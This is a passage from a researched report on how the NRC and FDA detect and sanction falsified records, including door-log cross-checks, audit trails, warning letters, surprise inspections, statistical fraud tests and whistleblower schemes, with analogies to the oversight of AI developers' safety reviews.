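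In May 2024 the NRC's regional office told the technician its preliminary conclusion that he had knowingly submitted false surveys on eight occasions between August and November 2021. He could reply in writing or ask for a private conference, where he could have a lawyer present but the NRC would question only him. The office also warned him to be ready to argue against a ban from NRC-licensed work. That August, about three years after the first of the eight surveys, the agency instead issued a notice of violation at Severity Level III, according to the NRC's *2024 Individual Actions*. It also issued a notice to Southern Nuclear, which it held responsible for the inaccurate records and for the surveys that never took place.

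### How other cases begin and end

The first sign of falsified records at Hatch came from the company. Such signs can also come from an NRC inspector or from an allegation, which the NRC's *Allegation Program 2020 Annual Trends Report* defines as a claim of impropriety "the validity of which has not been established". The NRC found that falsified records were a common subject of allegations in 2022.

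Some cases start without a specific accusation. The Office of Investigations also conducts short inquiries, called assists to staff, into things that puzzle the NRC's technical staff. The NRC's investigations report for fiscal 2021 describes an assist that led to three investigations at the River Bend plant. In one, an examiner had lost several pages of a trainee's test and falsified the test to cover the loss. In another, an operator had abandoned a plant tour on which they were supposed to be supervising a trainee. The NRC proposed a single $150,000 penalty for all three cases.

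Some cases are settled through mediation between the NRC and the company or individual, rather than by a sanction the NRC imposes. The agency may then issue a confirmatory order, which makes the agreed commitments binding. In one case from fiscal 2025, investigators concluded that a senior reactor operator had deliberately put inaccurate documents into his plant's system for reporting and fixing problems. The company settled through mediation, and the NRC separately issued notices of violation to two former operators.

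A confirmatory order reached through mediation can leave the facts in dispute. In 2022 the NRC accused a radiation safety officer at a medical facility of deliberate misconduct over the measurement of doses, which she denied. In mediation, the two sides agreed that they still disagreed about whether a violation had occurred. She promised improvements, and the agency agreed not to issue a notice of violation, according to the NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Individuals*. A confirmatory order therefore does not by itself prove that a record was false, and a reader needs to check its terms.

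The NRC refers the most serious cases to the Justice Department. Two employees of Mistras, a contractor, falsified calibration certificates for acoustic emission equipment, which detects cracks in metal by the sound they make as they grow. According to the NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2024*, the case was referred to prosecutors in August 2022, and both employees pleaded guilty in October 2023. In January 2024 they were banned from NRC-licensed work, one for five years and the other for two. The NRC then decided that it did not need to take further action.

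False calibration certificates are especially troublesome because they can make honest people's records wrong. A careful technician who uses a badly calibrated instrument will still record wrong readings, and nothing about her conduct will look suspicious. The same would be true of an AI developer's safety tests if someone falsely certified that the testing software worked.

Prosecution can take much longer than it did with Mistras. In July 2019, investigators referred a case involving a company called APINDE to prosecutors. The NRC suspended the company's licence the next month, after finding that it had issued the licence based on false information about the qualifications of the company's radiation safety officer. The suspension protected the public while the case was pending. The defendant pleaded guilty in September 2024 and received two years' probation in January 2025.

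### Checking logged rounds against door records

Plant operators make regular rounds to look at equipment and note its condition. On 1 March 1992, a shift superintendent at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire checked whether one operator had made his rounds. The security department kept computerised records of which key card opened which door. The operator had marked several areas "SAT", for satisfactory, but the door records indicated that he had not entered some of them.

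The NRC told the industry about Seabrook and several similar cases that April in *Information Notice No. 92-30* (1992). Seabrook's owner appointed a review team, which went through logs dating back to the plant's full-power licence and found more discrepancies, some involving licensed operators. The news prompted random checks at two Connecticut plants. The checks at Haddam Neck had found nothing by the time of the notice, but at Millstone several operators had logged rounds they had not completed. At Oyster Creek in New Jersey, the company was already randomly checking rounds against door records and caught several more. Across these plants, at least one person lost his job, several resigned, and others were suspended.

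The door system was installed for security, not to check operators' logs. This made its data better evidence, because an operator filling in a log would probably not have been thinking about it. The data were also already on file, so investigators could check old log entries against them. An AI developer's computers similarly keep billing and security records that could show whether a safety test ran on the day someone says it did.

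The NRC then had its inspectors look into the problem at plants across the country. In October 1993 it told licence holders, in *Verification of Plant Records (Generic Letter 93-03)*, that at about 30 sites at least one log entry conflicted with the security computer's records. Besides operators, contractors on fire watch had created inaccurate records at several plants, which meant that patrols the plants were relying on to make up for other weaknesses had not taken place.

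The figure of 30 is only a rough guide to how common false entries were. Plants differed in how many of their doors had electronic locks, and some companies examined far more entries than others, often because they had already found one discrepancy. Door data can also show only that a card opened a door, not that the person holding it looked at the pump inside. Several companies found that when a shift required two rounds, operators were generally thorough on the first and much less so on the second, a difference that might not appear in door data.

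The NRC was lenient in the 1992 and 1993 cases. It issued a notice of violation to every company with false log entries but fined none of them, because the companies had found and corrected the problems and disciplined the people involved. The agency took no action of its own against individuals but warned that it might in future cases.

Records were falsified again at Vogtle in Georgia, a plant the 1992 notice had mentioned because two technicians there had made up calibration data for part of the system that shuts down the reactor. In 2016, at least 13 Vogtle operators entered equipment readings and inspection results for areas they had not gone into, according to the NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees*. An NRC inspection uncovered the false entries, and the NRC proposed a $145,000 penalty against Southern Nuclear, which also runs Hatch. With that many people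 involved, either the practice had spread among the operators or each had worked out separately that nobody was checking.

### People and objects as a second record

Sometimes the best check against falsified records is a second person on duty. The Associated Press' *Nuke commission says radiation worker falsified records* (2017) reported that a senior technician at Vermont Yankee, a plant that had already closed, failed to test night-shift workers for radiation exposure between January and September 2016 and falsified the records. The workers did get their tests when a second technician was on duty.

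Inspectors can also uncover deception by asking to see a physical object, even if they have found no flaw in the company's paperwork. In the early 1990s, NRC inspectors tried several times to find three industrial scales that contained radioactive material, but could not. The Office of Investigations concluded that the scales were in the ground and that several people might have conspired to deceive the agency. The president of the company pleaded guilty to conspiring to dispose of the scales improperly and received three years' probation and a $30,000 fine (the NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-37* (1992)).

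### Maintenance on paper

False maintenance records can be harder to expose, because a machine that nobody has serviced often still works. At one power reactor, a security training superintendent skipped the annual inspection of the guards' firearms in 2019. When the NRC asked about it, he wrote in the maintenance logs that the inspections had taken place, and the company gave those logs to the agency. He seems to have made the false entries in response to the NRC's question, so an investigator would want to know when he made them as well as what he wrote.

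The following year, the NRC reported a similar case, possibly the same one, at Oyster Creek. A security training manager there had falsified weapons testing and maintenance records. After mediation, the NRC issued the company a confirmatory order and a $50,000 penalty.

At Turkey Point in Florida, two technicians who were supposed to work on a pump in Unit 4 worked on the matching pump in Unit 3 by mistake, and that pump shut down. They then completed the paperwork as if they had worked on Unit 4. An investigator would need to check what had happened to each pump, because someone really had worked on a pump and a closer reading of the work order would not have revealed that it was the wrong one. The nearest AI equivalent is a developer that tests one version of a model and reports the result for another.

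A supervisor and a department head at Turkey Point learned of the mistake and did not tell the control room, although the plant's procedures required it. The NRC issued notices of violation to both, and the department head's was the more serious. It also proposed a $150,000 penalty against the company for this case and a second false work order from 2019.

### Innocent mismatches

An audit that looks only for changed numbers can flag honest corrections. At the Columbia plant in Washington state, someone alleged that a technician had altered a radiation survey so that the plant would not have to post an area as highly radioactive. Investigators interviewed many witnesses and concluded that the technician had properly corrected an earlier survey.

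In fiscal 2025 the office looked into claims that trainee reactor operators had signed off periods of duty that they had not completed. It did not find enough evidence of deliberate falsification, but it found widespread misunderstanding of the rules. The 1993 inspections had found similar confusion among some operators, who thought that signing a log sheet meant only that somebody had done the round, not that they had done it themselves. At one plant, managers worked out that operators could not reasonably finish the required rounds in the time allowed, partly because they had to repeatedly put on and take off protective clothing. Complete daily logs are therefore suspect when the schedule leaves too little time for the work.

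### Counting the cases

The Office of Investigations opened 90 cases in fiscal 2025, the year to 30 September 2025. Of these, 11 were for suspected material false statements, 23 for alleged retaliation and 22 for other violations, and the other 34 were assists to staff. The office closed 62 investigations and 36 assists. The longer record of false-statement cases, by fiscal year, looks like this:

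| 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 23 | 16 | 15 | 18 | 6 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 11 |

The rise from 7 to 11 is a 57% increase, although Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* mistakenly called it a 57% decrease. With numbers this small, four extra cases are weak evidence of a real change.

The NRC no longer publishes how many investigations substantiated the allegations. For fiscal 2025 it reported that "100 percent" of closed investigations had gathered enough information to decide whether an allegation was substantiated, but not how many were. The agency had also left that figure out of its reports for the previous four years, although Morgan Lewis treated the omission as new. The last published rate is for fiscal 2020, when the NRC substantiated wilful wrongdoing in 18 of 53 investigations, or 34%.

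That rate covers every kind of allegation. In the five years to September 2019, investigators substantiated a higher share of false-statement cases, 50 of the 98 they closed. At power and research reactors, they substantiated 39 of 72 false-statement cases but only 4 of 99 retaliation cases. One likely reason is that investigators can often check a statement against another record, whereas a retaliation case depends on a manager's motive. The unsubstantiated false-statement cases may still have involved inaccurate records, because the office counts an allegation as substantiated only if it finds that someone acted wilfully.

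These figures don't measure how much falsification goes undetected. About 100,000 people work directly for the US nuclear power industry, and 11 new cases in a year could mean that almost all of them are honest or that few of the dishonest ones are noticed. A single case can also involve many people, as at Vogtle. The inspections of 1992 and 1993 are the best evidence that the count depends on how thoroughly people check, since one nationwide check found conflicting records at about 30 sites. But conflicting records are not always falsified, and plants have had three decades to improve since then.

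A sudden improvement in honesty is also an unlikely explanation for the fall from 18 cases in fiscal 2020 to 6 in fiscal 2021. Pandemic restrictions were still limiting travel and office work, and fewer people on site would have meant fewer chances to notice a false entry. Chance and the longer decline since 2016 could also explain part of the fall.

Any cuts to baseline inspections, the routine checks that the NRC makes at every operating reactor regardless of performance, could make misconduct harder to detect. Company checks caught the false entries at Hatch, Seabrook and Oyster Creek, and such checks could continue with fewer NRC visits. But an NRC inspection gave the first sign of a problem at Vogtle in 2016, and in a fiscal 2025 case in which a radiation safety officer had deliberately skipped the annual coordination with local police that the rules required. Many companies began checking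 their logs only after the NRC raised the subject in 1992, so fewer inspections could weaken the companies' own checks too.

If cuts did let more false records go undetected, the annual count of cases would probably fall, and the industry would look more honest. The NRC could guard against that false impression by publishing how many log entries its inspectors compared with door or dosimetry records and how many did not match.

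## How drug inspectors detect and correct falsified data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) depends on company records at least as heavily as the NRC does. More than 4,000 sites that make medicines for Americans are subject to its inspections. In September 2023, 58% of registered manufacturing sites were overseas, according to *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Testing a tablet usually destroys it, so nobody can test the ones patients swallow. The evidence that a batch is safe is mostly laboratory records written by the company that wants to sell it.

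A false record can make the drug itself illegal. Under federal law, a drug is "adulterated" if its maker did not follow current good manufacturing practice, the FDA's minimum rules for making and testing medicines, even if nothing is wrong with the tablets. The FDA can therefore act on a false entry without proving that it hurt a patient or that the person who wrote it meant to deceive anyone. It can send a warning letter, which publicly lists serious violations and demands correction, without establishing what anyone knew. The NRC's case against David Geisen failed on that question.

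### What a laboratory has to keep

The main record rules are in Part 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Laboratory records must include complete data from every test needed to show that a batch meets its specifications. According to the text on FindLaw, the laboratory must also record each sample's source, quantity and lot number, and the dates it was taken and received. The batch-record rule in the eCFR requires the company to record any sampling and name the people who performed, supervised or checked each significant step. An inspector can compare each of these details with another source.

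The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) explains how the agency reads these rules. The guidance is not binding, but most of it interprets regulations that are. Data integrity means that records are complete, consistent and accurate. The FDA wants each record to be attributable to a person, legible, made at the time of the work, original or a true copy, and accurate.

The requirement that records be "original" is stricter than it sounds, because many laboratory records are files that an analyst can rework. Chromatography, for example, separates a sample into its components and shows them as peaks on a graph, with the size of each peak indicating how much of that component is present. An analyst can redraw the baseline under the peaks to make the amount of an impurity look smaller. A printout shows only the final version, so the FDA requires the company to keep the electronic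 file. For infrared tests, a printout that omits part of the spectrum may be missing the sign of a contaminant.

Staff must record results as they get them. They may not jot numbers on loose paper, copy them into a notebook and throw the paper away. The FDA expects the computer to save each chromatography run when it finishes, not at the end of a series, and to log the runs that someone aborted. Otherwise an analyst who sees that a run is heading for a bad result can stop it and leave no trace.

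Changes made under a shared login don't meet the rule on attribution, because a record that "lab1" changed a file does not identify a person. The FDA allows shared accounts only for viewing data. It also recommends that administrators who can alter files and settings not be responsible for the records' content.

For electronic records, the eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* requires an audit trail, which is an automatic, time-stamped record of who created, changed or deleted data. A change must not hide the earlier entry, and the company must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record, so it may still help an inspector years later. The FDA compares reviewing an audit trail to looking for crossings-out on paper. Whoever reviews a record should also review its audit trail. Where the rules require data review before a batch goes on sale, the reviewer must check the audit trail by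 then too, while a bad batch can still be kept off the market.

Paper records need similar protection. The FDA suggests bound notebooks with numbered pages, or numbered blank forms that someone counts when handing them out and again when collecting them. A missing number shows that a form has disappeared, perhaps because someone wanted to hide an inconvenient first result.

The FDA also forbids "testing into compliance", which means repeating a test, or trying new samples, until one passes. A batch with only a 30% chance of passing any single test has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five tries (1 − 0.7⁵). A certificate that reports only the passing test is badly misleading about the batch, even though the reported result is accurate. Some laboratories have disguised the practice by labeling tests of real samples as instrument checks, which kept failures out of the official file.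 A company may reject a result only for a documented scientific reason, and it must keep the rejected result on file with the investigation that justified rejecting it. An AI developer could similarly mislead by running a safety evaluation five times and reporting only the run that the model passed.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) also requires companies to investigate any unexplained discrepancy, even after they have shipped the batch, and to extend the investigation to other batches that might be affected. Companies must fully investigate internal tips about falsified records too, whoever they come from, and can't handle them informally.

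### What inspectors compare

FDA investigators visit a plant before the agency approves a new drug, from time to time once the drug is on sale, and in response to complaints or other specific problems. The FDA tells them in its guide to inspecting laboratories to watch the laboratory at work and examine its raw data. At the end of the visit, they can give the company a list of their observations on a Form 483.

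Inspectors can detect falsified data by looking for tests that were left out of the report. In June 2015, investigators found that Zhejiang Medicine, a Chinese maker of drug ingredients, had been testing samples unofficially before the official analysis. According to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), the FDA saw apparently significant differences between the two sets of results, including unknown peaks that might have put batches outside their specifications.

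Deleted data can leave a gap that investigators notice. At the drugmaker Sri Krishna, investigators found that a quality control analyst had deleted at least two sets of data (FDAnews, *Sri Krishna Cited for Data Integrity Issues in FDA Warning Letter*).

On the first morning of a July 2024 inspection at Global Calcium in southern India, FDA investigators saw Excel files that included production reports. By the second day, the files were gone. The company later acknowledged removing them to "avoid unwanted conversation", the trade site PharmaNow reported. Production records also showed two drug ingredients being made on the same equipment at the same time, which is impossible. According to the same account, the head of production had ordered false records to overstate output and claim bonuses. If so, he mainly meant to deceive his employer, and misleading the FDA was a side effect.

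Investigators can also use documents that have nothing to do with quality control. The FDA says it routinely asks for shipping papers and similar records to reconstruct what happened, and it treats an email authorising the release of a batch as an official record. A delivery note can show that a test result was made up, much as the door records at Seabrook showed that rounds had been made up.

The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) listed the kinds of conduct cited in warning letters since 2014. They included audit trails that were disabled at the time of the inspection, unreported failing results, batch records signed by people who had not done the review, and records of activities that never took place. The last two are the drug industry's closest equivalents of a false claim that an AI model passed a safety review.

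### Samples that nobody took

FDA investigators spent five days in December 2025 at Laboratorios Jaloma, which makes over-the-counter drugs in Guadalajara, Mexico. According to the FDA's warning letter of 22 May 2026, *Laboratorios Jaloma S.A. de C.V* (2026), a microbiologist had recorded taking routine samples but admitted under questioning that nobody had taken them.

The FDA did not explain what prompted the question. But an inspector can check an entry like this one fairly easily on the spot, because a microbiologist who has taken a sample should be able to show the inspector something physical, such as a dish in the incubator. An invented result for a real sample is harder to expose, because the sample exists and may no longer be testable.

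The microbiologist also admitted to routinely counting bacterial colonies before the end of the incubation period required by the company's own procedure. Colonies need time to grow large enough to see, so an early count can make a contaminated sample look clean. The company confirmed the practice to the investigators. The recorded counts came from real tests, but with a shorter incubation than the record implied.

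A third problem concerned the gas chromatograph that Jaloma used to test ingredients. Several of its data files were missing from their folders, and the company had no backups. Nobody had switched on the audit trail, and the creation and modification dates on the files were wrong. The FDA didn't accuse anyone of deleting the files to hide bad results. Without an audit trail or backups, it probably couldn't have proved that, and an honest analyst who had lost the files by accident probably couldn't have proved that it was an accident.

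Jaloma answered within a month of the inspection. It said it had added start and end times to its incubator logbooks and trained its staff, and it promised internal audits, new software and regular backups. The FDA called the response inadequate, mainly because these measures concerned only future records. Jaloma had not assessed whether its existing data were valid or what the lost files might have contained.

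### Three reports with the wrong laboratory

Vedic Lifesciences, a research company in Mumbai, gave a client reports on three toxicology studies of an experimental drug. According to the FDA's *Vedic Lifesciences Pvt. Ltd* (2026), a warning letter dated 9 March 2026, two other laboratories had done the studies, and Vedic had replaced their names and addresses with its own in all three reports. It had also listed its own staff as study directors or quality assurance personnel and claimed to be storing the specimens and raw data. Vedic employees who had not taken part in the studies signed the reports.

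FDA investigators visited the supposed test site in January 2025. The quality assurance manager told them that Vedic had never had an animal facility. Vedic then acknowledged in writing that it had outsourced the studies. It said it used to hide its partner laboratories' names to "prevent circumvention", apparently meaning to stop clients from going to them directly.

The FDA's letter does not suggest that the toxicology results themselves were invented. The false names still mattered, because anyone who wanted to check the results would have gone to a company with no animals, specimens or raw data. By the time Vedic tried to correct the reports, one of the real laboratories had closed, and Vedic could not get that laboratory's reports amended. A report on an AI model could mislead in the same way if it named the wrong review team, even if someone competent had done every test.

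Vedic said it had stopped naming itself as the testing laboratory in 2022. The FDA was not satisfied, partly because the company gave no details of staff training and its new written procedure left out some of the changes it had promised.

*FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations, records refusal* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes two other recent warning letters. At HealthPartners Neuroscience Center in Minnesota, a final study report left out the deaths of two male rats, and the quality assurance unit had not properly checked the report against the raw data. Aeroflex, a Brazilian drugmaker, never answered the FDA's October 2025 request for records, despite several reminders. The FDA treats failure to respond as sufficient grounds for a warning letter, so a company can't avoid one by withholding evidence.

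A warning letter contains the agency's own findings, which no court has tested. The Jaloma and Vedic findings are better supported than most because the companies confirmed the main facts. The FDA did not try to determine in either letter who had intended to deceive whom.

### What the FDA demands next

After a data integrity finding, the FDA assumes there may be other false entries. Its letter to Jaloma set out the full list of demands. The agency had used much of the same text in an earlier letter to another company, Grupo Quimico (FDA, 2024), so the demands are close to a standard form.

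The FDA "strongly" recommends, but does not require, that the company hire an independent consultant. Hiring one does not relieve the company of responsibility. The consultant's independence matters because staff who produced or tolerated false records are poorly placed to investigate them.

The company must then find out how far the problem goes. It has to give the FDA its investigation plan, list every laboratory and system the plan covers, and justify anything it leaves out. It must interview current employees and also former ones, who no longer risk their jobs by talking and may know when a practice began. The FDA recommends that an outsider conduct the interviews. The company has to identify omissions, alterations, deletions, destroyed records and entries made after the event, and explain their causes.

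The regulator next demands a risk assessment covering both the drugs patients already have and those the plant is still making. A false record removes the reason for believing that a product is safe, even though it doesn't show that the product is dangerous. The company may have to notify customers, run more tests or recall products while it finds out whether they are safe.

Finally, the company must submit a management plan for making all its data reliable, including everything it sends to the FDA. The company must say whether the people responsible for the false records can still influence its data. The FDA also asks it to commit to annual audits by a qualified consultant for at least two years after the repairs, and asks whether it will appoint a chief integrity officer with the power to take anonymous complaints and have them investigated. The company must reply within 15 working days.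 If it can't finish the corrections by then, it must explain the delay and give a schedule.

A drug company that promises to hire an expert and improve its systems must still investigate individual failed tests. The Indian manufacturer Shimoga Chemicals offered to hire an outside data integrity specialist and review every batch it had made for the US market. In its July 2026 letter, the FDA (2026) replied that Shimoga had still not described a thorough investigation of one failing test result for a batch it had already sold in the United States.

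AI developers could adopt most of this list without waiting for a law. If a developer found that someone had falsely reported one model's review status, it could recheck earlier reviews the same person had handled and tell everyone who had relied on them. After Helen Toner checked the GPT-4 approvals, for example, OpenAI's directors could have asked for the documents behind every other approval Sam Altman had reported to them.

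### Import bans and rejected data

Under an import alert, border officials may hold a company's products without examining each shipment. The FDA placed all of Jaloma's drugs under an import alert on 23 April 2026, a month before it sent the warning letter. Legally, the goods need only "appear" to be adulterated, so the agency doesn't have to prove that they are. In practice, the company has to show that it has fixed its plant before it can sell in the United States again. The FDA may also withhold approval of new drugs that list the plant as a manufacturer.

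*Threat in Your Medicine Cabinet* (2025), a ProPublica investigation that Hwang helped report, found that over a dozen years the FDA had exempted at least 22 foreign factories from the ban, even though they had violated critical manufacturing standards. Inspectors described a "cascade of failure" at one of them in 2022. The FDA barred the factory but excused more than 20 of its drugs from the ban. A former inspector blamed the agency for letting such suppliers grow until "we can't go back". A regulator has trouble enforcing a ban on a supplier that patients depend on. Governments that build their own services on one company's AI model could have similar trouble enforcing rules against that company.

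The FDA can also refuse to rely on a company's data. It told drug companies that they would have to repeat studies done by Semler Research, a contract laboratory in Bangalore, after finding that someone there had substituted and manipulated samples from study subjects. Inspectors from the World Health Organization had found a spreadsheet on Semler's servers with detailed instructions for manipulating samples, according to FDA statements that the software company Ofni Systems reproduced. Semler's clients faced the expense and delay of repeating the studies even if they had known nothing about the fraud, which gives clients a strong reason to inspect their contractors.

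Under its Application Integrity Policy, which dates from 1991, the FDA can stop its scientific review of a company's pending applications when a pattern of false statements makes the data in them unreliable. The review resumes only after the company has investigated and the FDA is satisfied that the data are valid. In 2009 the agency applied the policy to a plant run by Ranbaxy, the Indian generics maker that a whistleblower had reported. The FDA notes in its 2018 guidance that its usual advice on fixing data problems follows advice it first developed for the policy, including removing the people responsible from any position where they can influence data.

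This sanction suits the offence better than a fine does. A company that falsifies data usually wants to get an approval sooner or more cheaply, and the policy delays that approval and others.

### Visits without warning

An announced visit gives a company time to tidy up its records. The FDA almost always arrives unannounced in the United States, but GAO's *FDA Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Its Foreign Inspection Program* (2022) explained that the agency has generally given up to 12 weeks' notice abroad. Several investigators told GAO that the notice made it harder to see how a plant worked from day to day. The FDA also relied on translators supplied by the company, which left investigators unsure how accurate the translations were.

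Investigators based in the FDA's offices in China and India made some unannounced visits, but the GAO found that they took part in only 27% of inspections in China and 10% of those in India.

The FDA had tried surprise visits before. In 2013 Altaf Lal, the new head of its India office, proposed making every inspection in the country unannounced or at short notice, and by December he had permission for a pilot. In January 2014, two investigators planned an unannounced Monday visit to a plant in northern India, but they feared that the managers had heard about it, so they went on Sunday instead. The journalist Katherine Eban, quoted by the blog Chemjobber (2019), wrote that the pilot's results were "instantaneous". Her account isn't a comparison of similar plants inspected with and without notice.

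The FDA later planned a second pilot, which the pandemic delayed. Between March and October 2020 the agency made three foreign inspections, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the two previous years. In 2022 the GAO criticised the agency for not having decided how to measure whether surprise made a difference. According to the GAO, the FDA supplied an evaluation plan in October 2023. In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad. RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY* reported that the agency made more of them in China and India in fiscal 2026 than the year before.

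The FDA argued that it had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign plants had advance warning (*FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities*, a repost of the announcement). This is a good reason to inspect foreign plants more closely, but it is weak evidence about the effect of surprise, because foreign and domestic plants may differ in many other ways. The FDA also chooses many of its routine inspections by risk, so the plants it visits are not typical. A fair test would randomly assign similar foreign plants to inspections with or without notice and compare the findings.

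Evidence from other industries supports the same conclusion but has similar weaknesses. *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*, a study of food plants in Finland, found that grades differed between announced and unannounced inspections and recommended more unannounced ones. The researchers could not test the difference statistically because the data included repeated visits to the same plants, but they thought most of the gaps were large enough to trust.

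*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (2026) examined the broader question of whether workplace inspections reduce rule-breaking, pooling five studies from Sweden, Canada and the United States. The risk of non-compliance was 32% lower with inspections, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 55% reduction to a 1% increase. Results varied so widely between studies that the average may not describe any real inspection programme well.

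Surprise visits probably help catch false records, mainly because convincing fakes take time to make. Nobody has yet measured how much surprise visits help in drug plants. The FDA may have made it harder to target the right plants. The health department's inspector general found that a revision of the FDA's inspection manual had dropped poor inspection history as a ground for an unannounced visit, according to Pink Sheet's *HHS OIG*.

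### Statistical tests for invented patients

Some false data can be detected from the published table alone. The simplest check is arithmetic. If 20 patients each give a whole-number score, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. This check, which researchers call the GRIM test, can't distinguish fraud from a typing error.

The Carlisle method compares the groups of patients in a randomised trial as they were before treatment. Because patients are assigned at random, the groups should differ in age, weight and other characteristics by about as much as chance would produce. Someone who invents patients may make the groups too similar or too different. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) reported that the method, applied to 5,087 trials with a strict threshold, flagged about 1.6% of those that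 journals had not retracted, or roughly 80 trials. Misprints and unusual trial designs can also produce odd figures, so a flag is a reason to ask for the raw data.

Examining raw data can reveal far more. The same review described a 2021 audit by editors of the journal *Anaesthesia*, who examined individual patients' data from 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020. They found false data in 44% of the trials and fabricated data in 26%. These trials were all submitted to one journal, so the figures are not an estimate for medicine as a whole, let alone for the trials companies send to the FDA.

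FDA inspections of clinical trials produce much lower figures. *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* (2025) covered 2,836 inspections from 2017 to 2023. Investigators issued a Form 483 after 17.5% of them and recommended the most serious classification, which calls for official action, for only 0.9%. *An FDA Analysis of Inspected Entities After Receiving Official Action Indicated Letters* (2021) reported that classification for 5% of an earlier set of 2,248 inspections. Falsified data may well be rarer in trials for a marketing application than in the average journal submission, because sponsors monitor these trials and expect the FDA to visit. Site inspectors and statisticians also look for different things. An inspector can check that a patient exists, and a statistician can notice that the data for two hundred patients are improbably similar, so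 low figures from one method don't rule out problems the other might find.

Software may eventually do some of this screening. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* (2021) described an experiment with 100 real laboratory samples and 50 fakes. The researchers made the fakes in three ways: choosing random numbers within the real range, reusing values from real samples, and deleting real values and filling in estimates. They trained machine learning models on half of the samples, tested them on the rest, and suggested that drug regulators could screen applications this way. However, the models were trained and tested on fakes made by the same method, while a real forger can use a method that was not in the training data.

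Statistical tests work best against people who copy data or make it up by hand. A careful forger can produce numbers with no obvious anomalies, and once a test becomes routine, forgers learn what to avoid. The tests also can't catch a company that reports genuine results selectively. Catching that requires comparing the report with the original plan. The COMPare project did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that the reports included an average of 5.4 outcomes each that were not in the trial's plan and were not disclosed as additions. If an AI developer wrote down its tests and pass marks before a safety review, the same comparison would be possible.

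### Long gaps, late letters and repeat offenders

Between inspections, a plant mostly monitors its own compliance. The FDA made about 1,700 inspections in fiscal 2019, when about 4,200 sites were subject to them. In fiscal 2023 it made 1,065, 36% fewer. At that rate, inspecting each of 4,000 sites once would take about four years. The FDA ranks sites by risk, so it inspects some more often than others.

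A shortage of experienced investigators is part of the cause. Investigators have generally left faster than the FDA has hired them since November 2021, and staff have cited travel, pay and workload as reasons. In 2024, the GAO recommended that the FDA address the remaining reasons investigators leave. The FDA described its hiring efforts in March 2026, but the GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

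Warning letters also arrive late. Jaloma's came five months after the inspection and Vedic's almost 14. The FDA's *Pratik Doshi, M.D. / Alembic Pharmaceuticals Ltd* (2026), which concerned consent forms rather than falsified data, came 16 months after the inspection of another laboratory, at the Indian company Alembic. The company usually learns of the problems on the last day of the inspection, so it can start repairs at once. Patients and customers, who might have stopped buying if they had known, may hear nothing until the letter appears.

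There also seems to be no reliable count of how many FDA cases involve falsified data. Companies that sell compliance products have put the share of warning letters citing data integrity at 15% and at over 60%, and IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025) gives roughly 80%. The figures may differ because the vendors counted different things. Including the FDA's warning letters about food and tobacco would lower the share, and a missing data file could count as a data integrity problem or as an ordinary laboratory violation. Since the letters are public, an independent researcher could produce a reliable figure by stating which letters and which violations count. That figure would still describe only the plants that the FDA chose to visit, not the whole industry.

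Some companies offend repeatedly. In 2026, Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA escalates action against Dabur India over systemic data-integrity and cGMP failures* reported that the FDA had rejected Dabur's response to findings that included deliberately falsified equipment logs, because the company had not addressed the systemic causes. At Sri Krishna, the inspection that exposed the deleted data was only the second in almost ten years.

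Jaloma has a longer history with the FDA. Investigators visited in September 2011, and the FDA sent the company a warning letter the following March, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA hits two Mexican firms with GMP warning letters* (2012). A summary in Global Key Solutions' *FDA WARNING_LETTER* shows that the FDA cited the same rule on complete laboratory records that it cited again in 2026. At that time the notebooks lacked weights, volumes and any sign of review by a second person. The FDA sent another letter in July 2020 and put the company on an import alert that August, after samples of one product failed testing. Five years later, the company's microbiologist was recording samples that nobody had taken.

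## Whistleblower channels and what they catch

FDA investigators may not visit a drug plant for years, but its employees are there every day, and some of them usually know which records are false. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing internally, to an authority or to the public. Whistleblowers are especially useful for detecting false claims that leave no record to inspect, such as an invented exemption from a safety review.

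For a whistleblower channel to work, people need somewhere to report, protection from retaliation and a reason to come forward. The reason can be conscience, professional pride or money, and the main US channels differ most in the financial rewards they offer.

### How the US channels work

Anyone can take an allegation to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), including by speaking to the inspectors stationed at a reactor. An NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids nuclear companies and their contractors from punishing employees for reporting a suspected violation to the agency or their employer. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in a violation. A worker who suffers retaliation can seek reinstatement and back pay through the Department of Labor. The NRC can separately penalise the company, but it does not pay rewards to whistleblowers.

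The False Claims Act lets a private person, such as a company insider, sue on the government's behalf a company that has cheated the government of money. The suit starts under seal, so the company may not learn of it while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to join. If the department joins and wins, the insider normally receives 15 to 25% of what the government recovers. If it stays out and the insider wins alone, the share is 25 to 30%.

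The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, pays an insider 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects when their tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The insider doesn't have to sue anyone and can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer.

The two schemes that pay whistleblowers cover only certain lies. A false statement about an AI model's safety review could support a False Claims Act suit if a federal agency bought the model partly because of it, and an SEC award if it misled investors. A lie that reached only the company's directors would usually support neither. The NRC's rule is broader within the nuclear industry, because a worker can report any suspected breach of safety requirements without showing that anyone lost money.

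### Ranbaxy

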